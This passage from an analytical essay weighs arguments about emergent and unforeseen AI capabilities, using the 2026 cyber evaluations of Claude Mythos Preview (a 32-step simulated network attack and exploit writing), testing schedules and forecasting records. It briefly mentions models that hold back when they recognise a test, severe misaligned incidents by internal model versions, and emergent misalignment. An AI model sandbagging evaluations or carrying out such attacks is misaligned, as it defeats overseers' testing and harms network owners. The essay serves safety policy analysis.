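The policy paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) calls this worry the Unexpected Capabilities Problem: "Dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and undetected", either during development or after release. It supports this with steep performance curves for tasks such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. It adds that nobody can test a model on every task, and that users improve models after release by fine-tuning them, finding better prompts or connecting them to tools such as search engines. These three causes of surprise have different remedies. Better forecasts of test scores would help with the steep curves, testing a wider range of tasks would help with the unexamined ones, and repeated testing would help with improvements made after release.

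An appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation* states the central claim more carefully, saying that in 2023 there was no rigorous method for reliably determining in advance whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities. This version is about forecasting methods throughout, so its meaning does not shift.

Another appendix responds to the 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues on metrics. Like Wei, it argues that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, and it adds that a forecaster who wants a smoother substitute must choose one without knowing which will work. For example, a wrong answer to a maths problem could count as nearly right because the number is close or because only one operation was wrong, and the two measures could lead to different forecasts. The appendix does infer unpredictability from sharpness, but it gives a reason for doing so, which most versions of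 the argument leave out.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, states in its summary that "new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably". "Emerge" here means "appear", and the sentence asserts unpredictability directly instead of deriving it from steep curves. The report focuses on "emerging risks", meaning risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Some of these risks are already causing harm. Neither phrase depends on the 2022 definition of emergence, though readers who know that definition may think of it.

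### The premises one at a time

Premise 1 needs only the 2022 definition, and the results that Wei and colleagues collected support it within single model families. Its weakness is that "the next model" is rarely just a larger copy of the last one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from training after pre-training and from extra computation when a model is used, rather than from size alone. Comparing models by size is therefore a less reliable way to predict what will change between releases than it was in 2022.

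Premise 2 requires both sharpness and unpredictability, and each needs its own evidence. Ganguli and colleagues chose their three tasks to illustrate jumps, so the tasks show that jumps happen but not how often. The hand-sorted list of 210 BIG-Bench tasks is more informative because it includes tasks that improved smoothly or not at all, though it is not a random sample of everything a model might do.

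This objection is weaker than it seems, because the argument requires only one dangerous jump. Suppose there are 20 dangerous capabilities, each with an independent 5% chance of jumping in the next release. The chance that at least one jumps is 64%. These figures are invented, but they show that a jump could be rare for any given capability and still be likely for at least one. The published examples can't provide an estimate of the real probability for each capability.

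Premise 3 holds only if dangerous capabilities behave like benchmark tasks. Most dangerous capabilities are compound tasks. Someone who attacks a company's network has to find a way in, move from one computer to another, gain more privileges and avoid being noticed, and a failure at any point may end the attack. Success at the whole task will probably rise late and steeply, because every step has to succeed. But performance on the individual steps improves earlier, so a tester who measures them separately may get a warning. This makes the premise's claim that dangerous capabilities appear sharply more plausible, but its claim that they appear unpredictably less so.

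A dangerous task can also depend on things outside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is hard to assess how much material barriers still hinder people seeking biological or chemical weapons. If obtaining equipment is the main obstacle, a sudden improvement in a model's laboratory advice may not cause a sudden increase in danger.

The conclusion about warning in step 4 depends on who needs the warning. A developer who tests a finished model thoroughly can discover a dangerous capability before the public has access to the model. That would justify precautions before release. Precautions before training are necessary only if a model can do harm before it is released. This could happen if employees give it real work or if someone steals it, and *Frontier AI Regulation* points out that theft is feasible before deployment.

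Step 5 also relies on the unstated premise that responding after the capability appears would be too late. If a developer could switch on an effective safeguard within an hour, even an unforeseen capability might do little damage.

### The argument without the word

Most of what is worth keeping in the argument can be put in terms of forecasts, margins and time:

1. Forecasts of this particular capability are unreliable.
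2. Between one release and the next, the capability can grow by more than the safety margin, which is the distance between the level that tests have shown and the level at which it would cause serious harm.
3. Countermeasures take longer than the interval between releases.
4. So people have to start on countermeasures before tests show the capability at the harmful level.

This version does not involve model size, chance level or new mechanisms. It also doesn't require a jump, so a capability that doubles steadily can meet all three conditions. The argument has to be made separately for each capability, so GPT-3's addition scores are no longer evidence about cyberattacks.

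The repaired argument is easier to refute than the original. Someone could refute it for a given capability by producing a forecasting method with a good record, showing that the margin is large, or demonstrating a fast countermeasure. Ruan and colleagues have already forecast scores well for four tasks on the 2022 list, but success on arithmetic or questions in Persian doesn't show that their method would work for attacks on a network.

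The argument is also relevant to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Waiting is the worse mistake when the second and third premises hold, because by the time the evidence is conclusive it is too late to prepare. How much to spend on preparation is a separate question that depends on the likely damage and the consequences of a false alarm.

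### Cyberattacks in 2026

Cyberattacks are the best-documented test of the repaired argument. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* compared Anthropic's newest model with earlier ones. The institute, a UK government body, had built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It completed the full attack in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed even once.

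If we count only finished attacks, the ability went from absent to present between two models, but the average share of steps completed rose from half to about two thirds. Ten attempts per model is a small sample. If both models had the same chance of finishing, all three successes would still have come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The rise in the average number of steps makes luck a less likely explanation.

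A modest gain in the success rate per step can produce a large gain in completed attacks, as with exact match on long answers. If a model succeeds at each of 32 steps with probability q, independently of the others, and one failure ends the attempt, it completes the attack with probability q^32. This is about 0.03 at q = 0.9 and 0.52 at q = 0.98.

This illustration fits the real results only loosely. To complete 16 steps on average, a model would need a q of about 0.953 and would finish about 22% of its attempts, but Opus 4.6 finished none. That could be bad luck, but the real steps probably also differ in difficulty, so that a few hard ones stop most attempts. Models can also retry a failed step.

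Other evidence suggests that the difference lay in long sequences. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* notes that Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of the institute's isolated "Apprentice" tasks, about the same as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic called the model a "step-change". They had worried most about its ability both to produce the components of an attack and to combine them into a complete one.

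### Was the change forecast?

In February 2026, two months before these results, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described fully autonomous attacks as limited because, as quoted by TechInformed, AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans. The systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. Mythos Preview did not refute this, since three successes in ten attempts is not reliable. The report was also describing the present, using evidence published before December 2025. But anyone who had planned the rest of 2026 around its assessment would soon have had to revise the plan.

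The AI Security Institute had also measured a trend. In May, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on models' "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that they complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025, the institute had estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

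Over a year, a time horizon grows 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so it didn't depend on one unusual result.

The AI Security Institute says that its fitted curve is not a prediction, so this was not strictly a failed forecast, but extending the trend would have underestimated the two models. Nobody can tell by how much, because they had nearly reached the limit of what the test can measure. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The institute could not say whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend. This uncertainty is evidence for the first premise of the repaired argument, since a forecaster who can't measure the present level accurately will have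 trouble predicting the next one.

### Margins and countermeasures

Anthropic's own tests show more clearly how much a capability can change in one release. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 almost never wrote a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) by itself. In one test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the test.

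In another test, they ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the crashes it caused on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at the third and none above that. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and ten at the highest, which means full control of the program. A tester who counted only full takeovers would have missed the progress already visible in Opus 4.6's less serious crashes.

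A developer who treated Opus 4.6's near-zero success rate as a safety margin would have lost that margin in a single release. It is less clear how close either model was to causing serious harm, because the AI Security Institute's simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. In April the institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

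The margin can also shrink between releases. The AI Security Institute writes that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases." In its tests, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

The third premise is about how long countermeasures take. Anthropic responded by giving Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair their software first. When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found, partly because the search had been going on for only several weeks. But Carlini and colleagues allow up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing its details, and users still have to install the repairs. By May,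 GPT-5.5 had also finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, so a second company's model had reached a similar level in less than 135 days.

AI can speed up repairs as well as attacks. OpenAI says its Codex Security tool has scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March, with over 70,000 findings marked as fixed by human reviewers and more than 500,000 counted as fixed by automatic checks. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, and the figures don't show how serious the flaws were or how long each repair took. The repaired argument requires only that attackers have the advantage in the short term. Carlini and colleagues think they could, though they expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the end.

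### Whether Anthropic trained for these skills

Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview's capabilities "have emerged very quickly". Shortly afterwards they write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and say that they "emerged as a downstream consequence" of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They use the same verb first to say that the capabilities appeared quickly and then to say that they appeared without explicit training, and a reader could easily take one as the explanation of the other.

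The statement is about Anthropic's aims and leaves open how much the training rewarded skills that attackers also need. Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. Training in ordinary programming may therefore have rewarded much of what an attacker does. They also point out that the model can't have remembered flaws that nobody had discovered, but its training text could still have contained many descriptions of similar flaws.

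SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to identify software vulnerabilities, which is part of this skill. An ability can therefore be emergent at one company, in the sense that it wasn't trained for, and a training goal at another. An attack using it would do the same harm either way. The difference matters mainly if developers forget to test for skills they didn't try to teach. Anthropic, however, was regularly testing its models on finding and exploiting flaws.

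### How often to test

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. To have time to respond to rapid change, companies have to test their models often enough and start at a low enough level of capability.

This can be put as a formula. Suppose that a capability doubles every d months and that a framework calls for countermeasures once a test shows it at a warning level. Let the harmful level be m times the warning level. In the worst case, the capability passes the warning level just after a test, and nobody notices until the next one. If t is the number of months between tests and c the number that countermeasures take, they will be ready in time only if

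t + c < d · log₂(m)

In the table, the margin is fourfold (m = 4) and countermeasures take 4.4 months, or about 135 days. The first two doubling times are the institute's estimates, and the others are hypothetical.

| Doubling time (months) | Months from warning level to harmful level | Longest safe interval between tests (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 11.6 |
| 4.7 | 9.4 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.6 |
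| 2 | 4 | None |

A developer who trusted the November 2025 estimate could have tested roughly once a year. If the true doubling time was 4.7 months, countermeasures could then have come more than six months too late, even though the capability had grown smoothly. With a doubling time of two months, no testing schedule would give enough warning, and the developer would have to start preparing earlier or choose a lower warning level.

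Tests can be scheduled by criteria other than calendar dates. *Frontier AI Regulation* considers regulating any broadly capable model trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. Developers can work out before training whether a model will exceed this threshold. But better algorithms make models more capable with the same compute, so the threshold would have to fall over time. The paper also considers exempting models that should perform worse than ones already shown to be safe. This exemption doesn't require forecasting when a dangerous capability will arrive, but a model that seems weaker may perform better than expected because it has better data or a more efficient algorithm.

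A threshold based on training compute also misses improvements that come from how a model is used. On the 32-step attack, Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and the AI Security Institute expects it would have gone further with more. An attacker with a larger budget could therefore get further with the same model than the testers did. The newer checkpoint shows that testing each model once, just before its release, can also miss a large change.

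Some developers have taken precautions before they were sure a model was dangerous. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. When developers add safeguards because they can't rule out danger, the safety margin grows with the uncertainty of their tests, but some harmless models will also be restricted.

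Tests before a model's public release can still come too late for the developer's own staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before letting Mythos Preview work more widely as an agent inside the company. The review looked for misaligned behaviour, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model, so testing the final version could not have prevented them.

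Testing more often also doesn't help if the tests all err in the same direction. This could happen with evaluation awareness, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says has become more common. A model that holds back whenever it recognises a test will get the same low score however often it is tested.

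## The opposite argument: smooth curves as grounds for reassurance and forecasts

Some people who reject the argument about unforeseen dangerous capabilities rely on criticism of emergence, usually the 2023 "mirage" paper. Their own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an ability appears to jump depends on the metric.
2. So emergent abilities are not real.
3. So developers can predict what larger models will be able to do.
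4. So nobody needs to worry about a dangerous capability arriving without warning.

Good evidence supports the first step for many of the published jumps. The second step follows only if "emergent" means sharp under every metric, and the third uses "emergent" to mean unpredictable instead. This switch is easy to miss because Schaeffer and colleagues define emergence as a change that is both sharp and unpredictable. By that definition, a gradual change isn't emergent, but it may still be unpredictable.

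### "Debunked by rigorous statistical analysis"

The second step reached the US Congress within a year. In December 2023 six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that was to house a new AI Safety Institute. The signatories were three Democrats and three Republicans, according to a press release from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). Their letter described work on emergent abilities as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". CSET reads this as a claim that the 2023 paper had debunked the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues.

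Three-digit addition is still emergent under exact match by the 2022 paper's definition, so "debunked" is too strong. The 2023 paper offers another explanation of why such curves look steep, which Wei and colleagues had themselves raised as a possibility.

"Rigorous" also needs qualifying. Schaeffer and colleagues describe one step of their derivation as "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry", but their experiments don't depend on it.

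The letter is evidence of only the second step. The press release describes the letter as a call for care in funding AI safety research, and a legislator can believe that one paper has been discredited without believing that AI is harmless.

### What the researchers wrote, and what they told reporters

The 2023 paper states its thesis more strongly in some places than in others. Its related work section says that the choice of metric is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", while the discussion says only that earlier claims "might likely be a mirage". But the lessons at the end are about choosing metrics, using proper controls and publishing models' outputs. The introduction mentions the fear that larger models might acquire dangerous capabilities without warning, and the paper never concludes that this fear is unfounded.

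The researchers went further in interviews. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) begins with an open letter that had called for a six-month pause in large AI experiments and warned of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". According to the article, readers need not worry about stumbling on artificial general intelligence by accident. Schaeffer says that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The experiments behind this forecast concerned arithmetic, existing benchmarks and small image networks.

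Schaeffer also told Stanford HAI that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". That phrase describes emergence in the complex-systems sense. A study of test scores can't determine whether a network has an internal organisation that its parts lack.

The three researchers made a different shift, from what a model can do to how it tends to behave, in an email quoted in Vice's *Scary ‘Emergent’ AI Abilities Are Just a ‘Mirage’ Produced by Researchers*. They described a common fear that a well-behaved model may be followed by a larger one that unpredictably becomes "toxic or deceptive or malicious", and answered it with their finding that capabilities grow gradually. But a model's addition score could rise smoothly however its willingness to deceive people changed. Later work on emergent misalignment showed how separate capability and behavior are, since training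 GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of insecure code made it give malicious answers with no change in its size.

Other reporters were more careful. The Decoder's *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged* reported that emergent abilities "may be" a product of the metric. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), the computer scientist Tianshi Li pointed out that the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," she said. This is the best short reply to the third step. But the blunter version has lasted. In March 2026, slides on emergent abilities for a reading group at Stanford included the question "Is this real?" and gave the 2023 paper's answer as "no".

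### Gradual and slow

Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the whole argument in a 2024 letter to readers, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. His example is a combination lock with ten digits, which works like exact match. The chance of getting all ten right seems to jump even though the number of correct digits rises gradually. He concludes that AI's ability to deceive, and to do harm in general, will also grow gradually, and that people will have "plenty of time to spot issues in advance".

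The lock example supports the first half of this argument better than the second. A safe stays closed when nine of ten digits are correct, so its owner and a burglar both care about the score that jumps, which measures whether the whole combination is right. Counting correct digits gives the owner early warning, but only if the owner knows to count them.

For dangerous tasks, a smooth metric can be hard to find. CSET describes an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. Some groups had a language model and others did not, and the models of the time did not seem to help. There is no obvious smooth metric for predicting the scale at which a future model would start to help. Even the results for those existing models came almost a year after GPT-4's release.

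Ng also moves from "gradually", which describes change as compute grows, to "slowly", which describes change over time. Suppose a score rises smoothly from 10% to 90% as training compute grows a hundredfold. If a developer quadruples its compute every year, the rise takes more than three years. If the developer increases compute a hundredfold between models, the whole rise happens in a single release. The curve is equally smooth in both cases, but the amount of warning depends on how quickly the developer increases compute.

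Smooth progress can also surprise people. Ng mentions that AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol astonished the public although Go programs had been improving for years. He means this as evidence of gradual progress, but it is equally good evidence that people can fail to notice such progress.

In his deception example, he compares AI with his two small children, who tried to mislead him during hide-and-seek. He heard the five-year-old whispering instructions to the three-year-old. A further difficulty is that clumsy early attempts at deception give a warning only if someone can observe them, and a model that recognises tests might be caught less often as it gets better.

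Ng adds the condition that people keep monitoring and red-teaming systems (deliberately attacking them to find faults). Those who worry about sudden capabilities want this too. The two sides still disagree about whether testing leaves enough time to respond, which depends partly on how fast a capability grows, even if it grows smoothly.

### "It was in the training data"

Another argument for reassurance relies on the sense of "emergent" that means a model wasn't trained for the ability. If a model learned an ability from its training data, the argument goes, the ability isn't emergent and so poses no special danger.

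Rogers and Luccioni, who made the best-known version of the training-data objection, don't draw this conclusion. They say the risks of language models are outside the scope of their paper. When they do mention safety, they have nearly the opposite concern, that belief in emergent properties makes theory seem irrelevant. They think developers then feel unable or not obliged to specify when a model is safe to use, and companies deploy it without good evidence that it works.

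Where an ability came from doesn't determine how much harm it can do. A model that learned from a chemistry forum how to make a poison is as dangerous as one that worked out the method itself. Some harms exist only because of the training data. Rogers and Luccioni cite an evaluation of 30 models by Liang and colleagues, in which the more accurate models were also more likely to reproduce copyrighted text.

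A better argument is that anyone could have found the same material without the model. This argument doesn't depend on emergence, and researchers can test it by comparing people who have the model with people who don't, as RAND did. The model might still help by finding scattered facts, explaining them or correcting a user's mistakes. A finding of no benefit also applies only to the models tested, and by 2025 several companies could no longer rule out such help from their newer models.

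Knowing which training data an ability comes from suggests a way to prevent it. O'Brien and colleagues showed that removing relevant documents could keep a model from learning hazardous biology. Such filtering is useful because learned abilities can still be harmful.

A University of Bath press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity*, makes a similar argument from the 2023 study by Lu and colleagues, which attributed most supposedly emergent abilities to in-context learning. The Engineer's *New study says AI poses no existential threat to humanity* reports that the team found a combination of instruction-following, memory and skill with language explains what models can and can't do. The university concludes that models "remain inherently controllable, predictable and safe".

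None of those three adjectives follows. A model that only follows instructions is as harmful as the instructions it gets, and even the release states that people can misuse the technology. Iryna Gurevych, who led the study, was more careful in TU Darmstadt's *LLMs*, a release about the same work, where she says that "our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

The Bath release also predicted that language models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" as they grew. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. One could defend the prediction by arguing that recent gains owe much to reinforcement learning and extra computation rather than to larger size alone. But that defence would be little help to a reader who took the prediction as a reason not to prepare.

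### A steady index and leaping benchmarks

Smooth curves also encourage people to forecast AI capabilities by date. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in a single Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimates that the best score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Epoch's September 2026 update, which measures growth since September 2024, gives 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the top score of 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra had the top score of 167 in September 2026.

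Single benchmarks can move very differently from Epoch's index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. By the ARC Prize Foundation's figures, the best model scored 0.50% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September under comparable conditions. Over the same months, Epoch's index would have moved about seven points at its recent rate.

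Both patterns can come from the same steady improvement. Suppose that a model's ability A rises by 15 points a year, and that its score on a test of difficulty D is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A − D)/2.5))

For three tests, with difficulties of 145, 155 and 165, this gives:

| Months | Ability | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 12% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4% |
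| 6 | 147.5 | 73% | 5% | 0.1% | 26% |
| 12 | 155 | 98% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 18 | 162.5 | 100% | 95% | 27% | 74% |
| 24 | 170 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 96% |

The average rises by 22 to 24 points every six months. The easy test gains 61 points in the first six months and the hard test gains 61 in the last six, while the other tests barely change in each of those periods.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores fit a curve of this shape fairly well. Under the formula, steady progress multiplies the ratio of points won to points lost by the same factor every month. On ARC-AGI-3 this ratio was about 0.005 in March, 0.43 on 24 July and 1.7 on 3 September. It roughly tripled each month up to July and then grew about fourfold in six weeks, which is a similar pace. The leap is therefore compatible with steady progress, but the curve was fitted after the fact to three models from two companies, and nobody could have calculated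 the factor from the 0.50% score alone.

Scores on new benchmarks are especially likely to leap because designers tend to choose tasks that current models fail. Scores that start near zero can rise through almost the whole range, and once they approach 100%, researchers move on to a harder test. People who follow the newest tests will therefore see more leaps than they would in a random sample of tasks.

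A smooth index curve offers little reassurance, because a dangerous skill may develop like the hard test, whose score stays at 2% or below for the first year in the table. A forecaster who knew the average perfectly would still not know when that score would start to rise. The index also covers only what its benchmarks measure.

Even the index has not grown at a constant rate. Epoch found that it rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year. A forecast that extended the old trend from April 2024 to September 2026 would have been about 17 points too low, more than a year's progress at the new rate.

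### Why a leap by date is not a jump with scale

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply over time, but they can't show a jump with scale, which is what emergence in the sharpness sense requires. The models differ in much more than size. They come from different companies, which chose their own data and training methods and don't say how large the models are.

Scores also depend on how testers run the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation gives two scores for the same model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles to a model and passes on its moves. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Better elicitation added 37 points without any change in the model. Comparing the March score with the 99.9% would count the gain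 from the software as growth in ability.

The same caution applies to a smooth trend over time. If developers found better methods just as the benefits of scale were shrinking, the index could keep rising steadily over time even as its curve plotted against scale flattened.

### How forecasters have done

People who forecast benchmark scores by date have a mixed record. In Steinhardt's competitions, which CSET says were for real money, forecasters badly underestimated language models in 2021 and did much better the following year. Two rounds are too few to tell whether they had learned something or the second year was easier to predict.

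Newer forecasts have also been too low. In a 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert expected a score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These misses show that informed forecasters, free to choose their methods and evidence, underestimated how much progress would be made by a certain date. This is a weaker sense of unpredictability than the 2022 paper's, because nobody had asked the forecasters to predict a large model's score from smaller models of the same family. As in Steinhardt's contests, they may have misjudged what companies would build rather than how skill grows with compute. The misses also don't show that the scores jumped, since forecasters can underestimate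 a steady rise.

They do count against the third step of the reassuring argument. If smooth curves were enough to make progress foreseeable, experts who could see those curves should not have been wrong by more than a factor of two. A simple extrapolation might have beaten the experts, but someone would have to test that on results not yet known and on many benchmarks, including those where progress stalls.

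CSET distinguishes the economic question of how large a model companies will train next year from the scientific question of what a model of a given size will be able to do. Organisers of forecasting contests could ask the two questions separately. A forecaster would estimate how much compute the largest training run of 2027 will use, then predict the model's score for each of several possible amounts. Once the result was known, the organisers could see which estimate was wrong. Only the score predictions would bear on emergence with scale, and the organisers would also have to fix the training method and the harness.
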